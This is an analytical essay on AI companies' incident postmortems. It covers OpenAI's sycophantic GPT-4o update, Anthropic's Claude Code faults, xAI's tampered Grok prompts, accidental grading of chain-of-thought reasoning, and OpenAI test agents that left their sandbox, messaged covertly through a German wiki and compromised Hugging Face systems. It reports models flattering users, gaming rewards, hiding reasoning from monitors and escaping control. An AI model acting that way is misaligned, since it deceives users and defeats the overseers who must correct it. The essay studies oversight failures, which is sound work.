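The May 2 post gets a 3 for process because OpenAI described what it knew at the time and why it went ahead, so it clearly did not use technical detail to obscure its decision. The post gets only a 2 for technical explanation. OpenAI gave dates and explained the mechanism, though only as an "early assessment", but it didn't estimate how many conversations went wrong or publish the weights of its reward signals.

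The two posts are also not quite consistent. On April 29, OpenAI presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but three days later it wrote that the April update had introduced this feedback as an additional reward signal. Willison was surprised that OpenAI hadn't used the feedback this way before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI may previously have used it less directly, but neither post explains the difference.

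To reach a 4, OpenAI would have had to disclose who made the decision and under what pressure. It wrote only "we decided to launch". Three months later, in the Georgetown Law brief, four former technologists at US government agencies were still asking who had authorized the release, how the approval process worked, and what results the update had needed for approval.

OpenAI also didn't say how many testers objected. "Some" could mean two out of forty or thirty out of forty, and the launch would be much harder to defend in the second case. The post doesn't mention whether anyone went back to the testers to ask what felt wrong. It also doesn't mention whether a deadline or usage target influenced the decision, but that omission is hard to interpret because there may have been neither.

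### What reporters found

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported some of the missing details in The New York Times after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH. A member of the team told the reporters that it had seemed off to them because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in exaggerated language. OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and chose HH anyway.

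To its credit, OpenAI admitted the main and most embarrassing point, that it had launched despite its own testers' misgivings. This matches what employees told the newspaper's reporters six months later.

The two accounts differ over how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an objection that amounts to sycophancy without using the word, and three employees told them that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true. The article implies that the channel existed before the launch but doesn't date it, and a discussion on Slack might not count as part of the testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy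 in GPT-4o "for a while". Still, the article gives the impression that the team knew fairly well what was wrong, rather than having only the vague feeling that the postmortem suggests. If the article is right, OpenAI's account makes the decision look more excusable than it was.

OpenAI also didn't mention in the postmortem that HH brought people back more often. It said its A/B tests generally measure "usage patterns", among other things, but about this test it disclosed only that users seemed to like the model. The omission matters because a flattering chatbot may bring people back without helping them. According to the article, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025 for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. The reporters don't say whether Turley made the final decision.

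The evidence on usage pressure is mixed. On OpenAI's podcast in summer 2025, Turley said the company doesn't optimize for time spent and cares about long-term retention, such as whether people come back after three months (OpenAI, 2025). Lambert, who had talked to people who train model behavior at several AI companies, reported that they weren't thinking about user retention at all, and attributed what happened with HH to a training and evaluation error. But those people may not have been the ones who chose between HH and its rivals. The reporting shows that returning users counted in HH's favor, but not that anyone had set a usage target for April or that there was a deadline. In October 2025, six months after HH, OpenAI adopted a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

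Reporters also questioned whether the rollback fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI said the restored version, GG from late March, had "more balanced" responses, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal article from early 2026, republished by To Vima, also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. If so, the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April can explain why HH was worse than GG, but not why GG was already too flattering.

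An older cause may be OpenAI's use of user preferences to train GPT-4o. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people involved in the training. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which answers they preferred. Employees called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people loved them in blind comparisons on LM Arena, a public site that ranks models by votes. Engineers therefore kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

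Those warnings are not in the postmortem, and the staff who gave them may not have been reviewers. But if the Journal's sources are right, the testers' unease in April was at least the second warning, and an earlier one had identified the cause.

### Could unease outweigh good data?

OpenAI admitted that it had been wrong to launch the update, but it described the decision in a way that made launching sound almost sensible. It said the choice was whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

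There is a reasonable case for overruling reviewers. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to check before the release, and that most looked strong. He writes that models that seem slightly weird are common, and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them or to be sure that anything is. Researchers also learn over their careers to trust measurements over hunches, usually for good reason.

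Testers' tastes can also differ from the public's. On the podcast, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled that only a small fraction of heavy users had complained about the April update and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

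Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault, and testers feel something is off in nine out of ten faulty updates and three out of ten sound ones. In a hundred updates, they would complain about nine faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so three-quarters of their complaints would be false alarms. These rates are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published real ones. But if the real rates were similar, a company that scrapped every update its testers disliked would scrap many sound ones.

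However, OpenAI had options besides launching or scrapping the update. Given a one-in-four chance of a serious fault and 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a few days' delay to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm by comparison. OpenAI could have given fifty bad business plans to both HH and the version it was replacing, then compared the answers. It also had other finalists, which may have had less of the problem, though it isn't clear that Model Behavior had tried them.

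The good A/B results should not have reassured OpenAI much either, though such results would be reassuring about most other faults. If testers suspect that a new model is worse at explaining things, but thousands of users prefer its explanations, the testers are probably wrong. But people tend to like flattery, at least at first, so a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test. OpenAI had also trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, which are among the things its A/B tests count, so it was partly testing the model on what it had trained it to do. Choosing the candidate that users liked best would make this problem worse, because it favors whichever version flatters most effectively.

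I think the decisive objection is that there is little point in asking experts to look for what the other tests miss if their warnings count only when those tests confirm them. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That is too strong as a general rule, but it fits what happened in April 2025 well.

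Another argument for launching is that a company can always undo it. Chen and Turley both defended releasing quickly and pulling back whatever doesn't work, because a company learns things from real use that it can't learn from internal debate. That policy is good for a clumsy menu or a slow feature, but a rollback can't undo a conversation in which the chatbot has encouraged someone to act impulsively. In this case, the rollback also began four days after the release did, and it restored a model that was still too flattering.

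The defense is partly right. Vague unease shouldn't automatically stop a launch supported by good data, but someone should have to find out what is causing it, particularly when the data come from the people the model may be flattering. OpenAI described no such attempt in its postmortem and conceded that it should have paid closer attention. On this evidence, its decision to overrule the testers was not reasonable.

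This verdict is easier to reach in hindsight. The public learned about the testers' concerns because the update failed. If the testers had had the same concerns about earlier updates that turned out well, nobody outside OpenAI would know. OpenAI could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how often its testers object and how often they are right.

OpenAI did commit to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which more or less abandons the defense. But it didn't specify who could invoke the new rule or how many testers would have to object. The people who want to launch may therefore still decide whether the testers' unease is serious enough to block a launch.

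### Other accounts of overruling

OpenAI's postmortem is unusual among the accounts from 2024 and 2025 described above. Neither Anthropic's post about its three bugs nor OpenAI's outage reports mention a reviewer who objected to a release. Other companies may have published similar admissions.

Even OpenAI did not always mention that expert testers had noticed something before the launch. When the podcast's host asked about the sycophantic update, Chen explained how training on thumbs-up clicks can go wrong if the company balances it badly, and praised the speed of the response. Turley called the episode an important lesson. Neither mentioned the testers in that exchange, although OpenAI had written about them two months earlier. It was a casual conversation and nobody asked about testers, so the omission may mean little. But listeners would have learned about the technical cause and the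 quick repair and not about the testers, much like readers of the April 29 post.

In the same episode, Chen readily described doubts before a different launch. The night before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and, as Chen remembered it, found only about five of the answers acceptable. Not everyone at the company thought ChatGPT was ready, but OpenAI released it anyway, and it became enormously popular. Turley concluded that people inside the company are often wrong about AI and need frequent contact with reality.

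It isn't clear that Sutskever opposed the launch, so this may not be a case of overruling. But a company has a strong incentive to tell stories about doubters who turned out to be wrong. If most of the stories that circulate inside a company are like this, its managers will learn to discount their reviewers more than the full record justifies.

In December 2025, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.2 while trying to catch up with Google. Some employees asked for more time to improve the model, but executives overruled them, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Journal. The article doesn't establish whether these employees were reviewers, or whether they had found a specific fault or merely thought the model could be better. If they only wanted a better model, the executives may have had a good case for going ahead.

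## Weak checks before release

Some faults reach users even though no reviewer objected, because the checks before release could not have caught them or did not apply to them. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy.

A launch gate is weak if it lets through a fault that the company could, at reasonable cost, have set it up to stop. The gate for the furniture shop's refund chatbot could have been weak in any of four ways.

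| Weakness | At the furniture shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test compares refund answers with the current policy | Write the test |
| Test that doesn't block | The test finds wrong answers, but the result only goes into a weekly report | Let a failure stop the release |
| Exempt change | The shop tests new chatbot versions but treats a rebuilt search index as maintenance | Test index changes too |
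| Review that people can bypass | Two people must approve each change, but anyone with the password can put one live | Make the system refuse unapproved changes |

Each weakness needs a different fix. If the shop writes an excellent refund test but never runs it on a rebuilt search index, the false refunds will get through again. So if a company admits only that its checks failed, customers can't judge whether its fix will work.

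### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

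The earliest was Anthropic's deliberate choice, on March 4, to lower the default setting for Claude Code's reasoning effort from high to medium. More effort usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

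Anthropic had tested medium effort before making it the default in Claude Code. The model did slightly worse on intelligence and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted the loss and released the change. It isn't obvious that the test result should have stopped the release, because almost any gain in speed lowers quality somewhat. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. On April 7, after 34 days, the company restored the higher default. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

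The second change was meant to reduce processing when someone returned to an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next message cheaper, but after a period of inactivity the text drops out of the cache and has to be processed again. From March 26, if a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then carry on as usual.

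Claude's old reasoning was meant to be cleared once after a break, but a bug caused it to be cleared again with every later message. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to restructure some payment software, then takes a 90-minute lunch break. The first message after lunch removes the morning's old reasoning, as planned. But every later message also removes all but the latest block of reasoning, so by the fifth message Claude no longer has its reasons for an edit it made after the second. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

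The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by employees. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic then made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic describes stale sessions as a "corner case". They may be rare among all sessions, but the change affected only stale sessions, so any test of it had to cover them. Anthropic doesn't say whether any test resumed an idle session and then sent several messages. If none did, Anthropic omitted a simple test, but if one did and the fault didn't appear because of an experiment, Anthropic was mostly unlucky.

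The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command or opening a file) and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no decline in weeks of internal testing. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found that the limits lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limits on April 20.

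Anthropic writes that the line had an "outsized effect on intelligence", but a 3% drop on one evaluation is fairly weak evidence for that. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size. If a model usually solves 400 of the 500 tasks in a test, its score can easily move by two percentage points between runs by chance, and a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a larger drop in one of them. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line was sensible either way, since shorter answers were a minor benefit.

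All three explanations score a 4 on the technical scale. Anyone can switch the effort setting and compare the results, and an engineer could send the same clearing instruction through Anthropic's API, because the post names it. The post also quotes the length limits word for word. A 4 is easy to earn for a prompt, since publishing one sentence lets outsiders try it.

The default setting and the length limits both get a 3 for process because Anthropic explains what it knew and why it went ahead. The caching bug gets a 1. Anthropic says its automated code reviews lacked access to related code, but it doesn't describe what anyone considered before releasing the change.

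To score a 4, the postmortem would also have to describe the pressures on the people who decided. All three changes were likely to reduce how much computing each user consumed, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had grown so fast that its infrastructure was "stretched". In the postmortem, Anthropic mentions speed, users' costs and wordiness, but not its own capacity. Capacity may have played no part, but customers who suspected rationing probably noticed the omission.

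### Would the promised checks have worked?

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This passes the remedy test easily, because a broader set found the fault once the company ran it. We can infer that Anthropic had not previously run all the available tests on prompt changes.

Anthropic also told its developers to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. It had written the length limits for Opus 4.7, but they also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose users this rule would have spared. However, Anthropic describes the rule only as guidance, which people can overlook.

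For "any change that could trade off against intelligence", Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which it observes a change for a while before treating it as settled. It is unclear how much these would have helped in March, because Anthropic already knew from its own tests that medium effort somewhat reduced intelligence, and users complained soon after the launch. A soak period would have shortened that failure only if complaints could have led Anthropic to reverse the change, and Anthropic hasn't said how many complaints would be enough or who would judge them.

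The new rule might not have applied to the caching change, which Anthropic saw as an efficiency improvement. An engineer deciding in March whether the change could reduce intelligence might have said no, because it was designed to remove old reasoning only once, and the change would then have skipped the soak period. The rule may therefore exempt changes that people wrongly believe are harmless.

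Anthropic tested one remedy on the original bug. It gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change together with the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is therefore giving its reviewers access to more code. However, the bug was released three weeks before Opus 4.7, and the extra code apparently would not have been enough for the model that customers had in March. The missing code therefore counts as a process cause only if Anthropic's engineers could already have used Opus 4.7 for reviews. That is possible, because they had begun preparing Claude Code for the new model a few weeks before its release.

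These promises also follow Anthropic's September 2025 promise to build more sensitive evaluations. In March 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. This time the faults were in the product rather than the servers, so Anthropic may have kept its earlier promise and still missed them at first.

### Grok and the review of its prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. It had three well-known failures in 2025 that involved its instructions. In the first two, xAI attributed the change to the instructions to someone who had acted without permission.

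In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who ran its engineering, replied on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Unlike a blameless postmortem, his account put the blame on one employee.

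The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes another of Babuschkin's replies, in which he wished the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation". His wording suggests that asking was optional. If xAI had required a second person to approve the change, the employee could not have released it without asking. Users reviewed the change only after its release, yet Babuschkin thought that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let them read the prompt and had removed the line as soon as they complained.

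At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and, in one case, a photograph from a dog show. The next day xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not say who made the change.

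xAI's explanation would have been more useful if it had said how the person got around the review, though it didn't need to name anyone. A stolen password, an emergency procedure and a rule the software didn't enforce would each need a different fix. xAI still gets a 1 for process because it admitted that it had a review and that an employee could bypass it. The technical explanation also gets a 1. The company identified the prompt as the source and said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it didn't publish the wording or explain why the topic turned up in answers about baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist quoted in Newsday (2025), guessed that someone had written in a fixed response and made a mistake that caused it to appear much more often than intended.

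xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The promise passes the remedy test, and it implies that in May they still could, three months after the first incident. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. In The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), there is a warning about the limits of this. In tests that April, Grok had stopped repeating its criticism of Musk and Trump although xAI said the prompt had not changed, so the company probably had other ways to steer it. Asked to be more open about those as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

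### Sixteen hours in July

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users instructions for breaking into a man's house. xAI switched Grok off on X that evening and published an explanation late on July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

According to xAI, the fault lay in an update to an "upstream code path", the software that prepares input before the language model receives it, and not in the model itself. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the update added deprecated instructions (ones marked as obsolete but not yet deleted) to Grok's input. It was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers tested the instructions separately and identified three that had caused the problem. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two directed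 it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok would add hateful replies to threads that were already hateful.

This is a good technical explanation and gets a 4, though that score is slightly generous. An engineer could test it by giving a model the same lines and a hostile thread, but nobody outside xAI can check how the lines got there.

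Someone at xAI must have written the deprecated instructions. In its statement, the company didn't say who, when they had last been in use, or whether anyone had approved them. "Deprecated" makes the whole set sound old, but some of it was recent. The set included "You are extremely skeptical" and "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which Newsday had found in the official prompt that xAI published in May, less than two months earlier. This doesn't show that the three harmful lines were equally recent or had ever passed a review.

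xAI also left out a change that it had made in public. On July 6, as Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, reported from the GitHub logs, the company rewrote Grok's prompt and told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that the new version also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On the morning of July 8, hours before xAI switched the bot off, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was already reporting complaints about the new instructions. That night xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line.

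It is hard to tell how much this line contributed. The timing favors xAI's explanation, since the line had been live for more than a day before the code update and the worst posts came after the update. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on July 15 the company restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, and describes no second outburst. But xAI removed the line within hours, so somebody there apparently suspected it. The two sets of instructions both encouraged Grok to offend people, and may have had more effect together than either would have had alone, as OpenAI's training changes did in April. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Grok merely echoed its users. The historian Angus Johnston also disputed that idea, according to an article republished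 by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The general direction of the July 6 rewrite probably came from xAI's leadership. In June, Musk had called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, the answers to more than half had moved to the right by July 11, and some of the changes followed Musk's complaints. This evidence doesn't establish who approved the wording or whether anyone tested it before release.

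xAI's accounts describe its reviews only in general terms. It said it evaluates each new language model, connects it to the bot and then tests the two together, but not whether the update of July 7 had gone through any of this. In August, Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", one that had "deviated sharply" from the company's rigorous processes, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She also wrote that xAI conducts extensive evaluations before any update to Grok. If it evaluated this one, the tests missed instructions to offend people and imitate hostile posts. If it didn't, then "any update" is wrong, and either this kind of change was exempt or someone skipped the evaluation. Lim's word "deviated" points faintly toward the second possibility.

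An exemption seems the most likely explanation to me, although xAI never admitted one. After May, xAI had promised to guard the prompt. In July, the harmful text came from other code, which a rule about the prompt might not have covered. Grok also received instructions that were not in the public version on GitHub.

In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of senators and House members asked xAI which checks it had added after May, whether it had followed a different process for the July update, and whether there had been any signs of antisemitism beforehand and, if so, why it had released the update. Answers to these questions would have earned a 3 for process. The public statement gets a 0 because xAI promised additional testing before releases but never specified what had been missing. Lim's letter to a different group of lawmakers was no more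 specific, though one of them, Tom Suozzi, called it thorough, perhaps because it contained so much technical detail.

The day after the posts, xAI released its next model, Grok 4. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details. Within days xAI had to correct two more faults. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI explained both faults clearly and published the changes to the prompt, as Willison recorded, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention any testing. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company commits to a full assessment of its models' systemic risks at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". This largely leaves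 xAI to decide whether a new prompt or code path triggers an evaluation.

### A training rule that nothing enforced

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a weak check at an earlier stage. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other models, to check whether a model intends to misbehave. This works only if training doesn't teach the model to make its reasoning look good, so OpenAI's policy was not to base training rewards on the reasoning.

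If a grader can see a model's written reasoning, training can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does. Suppose a model writes that it will pass a programming test by copying the expected outputs, and the grader gives it a low score for this. After enough low scores, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing it down, and the developers can't easily tell which.

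OpenAI found that graders had been able to see the models' reasoning during parts of the training of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training episodes. The company built a system to detect the fault automatically and ran it on past training. It concluded that the models' reasoning had probably not suffered much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw a draft, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added.

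The remaining doubt is about rare behavior. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, that would be only 15 of every million episodes overall, and OpenAI's measurements could have missed the effect of punishing those mentions. But a large training run might contain enough such episodes to teach the model not to mention the goal. OpenAI knows the size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive. It did add answers to the most important of the reviewer's other questions before publishing.

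Redwood's review discusses the possible damage at length but relays no explanation from OpenAI of why nothing had enforced the policy before. The new system, introduced as a remedy, found the fault in old training runs, so an equivalent system would have found it at the time. We can infer that OpenAI had a rule but no reliable test of whether its engineers were following it. This is stronger evidence than most promises provide, because the company tried the remedy on the original failure.

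Outsiders could not have known this. Shortly before, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for its Mythos model, and the same error had affected two earlier models. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes for one of those earlier models.

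Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error. When 8% of episodes were faulty, a check of 100 random episodes would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one faulty episode. For the smaller error, the chance would have been below 1%, so Anthropic was very unlikely to catch it through spot checks. The larger error is a clear case of a missing test, provided the person checking knew that graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning.

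### Which weaknesses companies admit

| Failure | Weakness in the gate | Did the company state it? | Technical | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort | Test that didn't block | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code's caching bug | Possibly a missing test | In part | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code's length limits | Prompt changes exempt from broader tests | In part | 4 | 3 |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review that people could bypass | Yes, but not how | 1 | 1 |
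| Grok, July 2025 | Probably an exempt change | No | 4 | 0 |

Companies seem to admit missing tests more readily than other failures. OpenAI did so after the sycophantic update, and Anthropic conceded in both of its postmortems that its evaluations had been too weak or too narrow. Anyone can overlook a test, so a company can admit the mistake without accusing anybody, and it can announce the new test in the same post.

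A company can also admit fairly easily, at least in outline, that someone bypassed its review, because it can present itself as the injured party. xAI did so within two days in May. It is harder to admit that the review had depended on employees choosing to follow it.

Anthropic openly said it had accepted a loss that its own tests had shown. But it could hardly have called the default setting a bug, because it had announced the change inside the product in March and explained its reasons there. We don't know how many companies accept similar losses without telling anyone.

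Companies state exemptions from testing less clearly than any other weakness. Anthropic came close to admitting one when it promised broad tests for every prompt change, and xAI didn't mention the possibility. A company may be reluctant to admit an exemption because it is usually a choice that somebody made to save time, and because the admission could lead customers to ask what else is exempt. The omission may also be innocent. Engineers may not have thought of a code path or a line in a prompt as a release, in which case nobody wrote the exemption down and the people who wrote the postmortem could have missed it too.

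## Missing owners and warnings that reached no one

A check that works can still prevent nothing if nobody has to act on its result. The complaints about the furniture shop's false refunds, for example, reached only the billing department. A risk like this has a missing owner, because somebody in the company has seen it but nobody has both the duty and the authority to act on it.

When a risk has no owner, warnings about it don't reach anyone who can decide what to do, whereas an overruled reviewer's concern does. If the head of product had been responsible for the chatbot's promises, received the complaints and decided to wait a week, the failure would have been an owner's bad judgment. Customers would have trouble telling these failures apart, because in each case the company knew something about the risk and carried on.

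### Why internal tests need owners

A launch usually has some kind of owner, because it has a date and can't happen until someone approves it. An internal test that is already running, however, continues until someone stops it. A warning during a test therefore has no effect unless it reaches a person who has the job of judging it and the power to stop the test.

This mattered less when a model under test could only produce text for the people testing it. Companies now test agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own and use tools such as a command line. An agent can affect other people's computers even if it has never been on sale.

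Safety rules built around launches may leave no one responsible for these decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities. It required safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical", where they applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. If OpenAI never meant to sell a model below "Critical", it could therefore train and test it without making any decision that the framework covered, though other internal rules may have applied.

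Decisions about internal work can have owners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a February training run for a model called Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Somebody evidently had the duty to look for such signs and the authority to discard expensive work because of them.

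### OpenAI's warnings before July 11

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report about the incident and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the technical report, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times before the compromise.

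| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent taking part in unauthorized messaging, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the messaging |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found a compromised internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
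| July 19 | A security alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

OpenAI doesn't identify the team that noticed the problem in late May or say whom it told. The team may have reported the problem to people who regarded it as a curiosity of training and didn't see what the report meant. Or it may have told nobody, perhaps because it had nowhere to send a report.

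The June 27 alert offered a better chance. Responders linked the activity to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was "not required". OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Models in the test were asked to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so the staff may have thought the apparent attack reported by a security tool was part of the test.

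"Advised" also suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, perhaps the researchers running the test. If so, the on-call staff had to judge the alert but couldn't stop the run, and the researchers, who could, might reasonably have taken the advice as permission to continue. The test would then have gone on without anyone being especially careless.

OpenAI reacted much more firmly on July 5, after the agents' activity brought down the internal service. Responders took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. But OpenAI says the existence and significance of the agents' message exchange "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

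That is odd, because the responders of June 27 had apparently discovered it eight days earlier. OpenAI's blog post mentions only the team that saw the messages in late May, so a reader might suppose that only a distant part of the company knew. According to the technical report, the response staff themselves knew. However, the sentence about June 27 is slightly ambiguous, and OpenAI may have added the detail about messages with hindsight.

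Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access. This restart was the closest thing to a launch decision in the incident. OpenAI mentions it only briefly in both documents and doesn't say who approved it.

These decisions count as process causes if a different choice would have helped. Pausing the test on June 27 might not have been enough. OpenAI did interrupt its tests in July, fixed the problems it knew about, and lost control again almost at once. It had also trained the agents responsible during the weeks of unauthorized messaging, so they may have learned to look for such channels. But anyone who knew about the messaging would have had good reason to ask, before restarting, whether the agents would find another way to do it, and OpenAI could have delayed the restart until it had an answer. The July 7 restart therefore meets the condition fairly clearly,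 while the June 27 advice meets it less clearly.

OpenAI received another warning in the final days before detection but didn't recognize it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. This is understandable, since the announcement didn't point to OpenAI. The alert that OpenAI did act on came two days later, eight days after the models had first got into Hugging Face's systems.

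Someone outside OpenAI had also seen strange behavior. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how agents left messages on a German wiki, where an administrator was deleting their pages by June 19. OpenAI later acknowledged the episode. The administrator may not have known at the time whose agents they were, and even a company that wants to hear this kind of warning can easily miss it.

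### "Could have" and "should have"

Early in the technical report, OpenAI limits its subject to "the technical lessons learned" and adds that it is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to such incidents. This limit shapes the rest of the document, including the table of key technical events at the end, which is timed to the minute. The table includes the first two-way exchange between agents on a second internal service, on June 17, but omits the team's observation in late May and the alert and advice of June 27. Someone who read only the table would not learn that anyone at OpenAI had noticed anything before July 5.

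Publishing the technical part first is defensible because other companies were testing similar models and needed to know quickly what could go wrong. A fair account of people's decisions also requires interviews, and a hasty one might blame the wrong people. But OpenAI published the report five weeks after announcing its involvement, and in that time it had searched millions of records of model behavior. The advice of June 27 probably involved only a few employees, and OpenAI could have asked them why they gave it.

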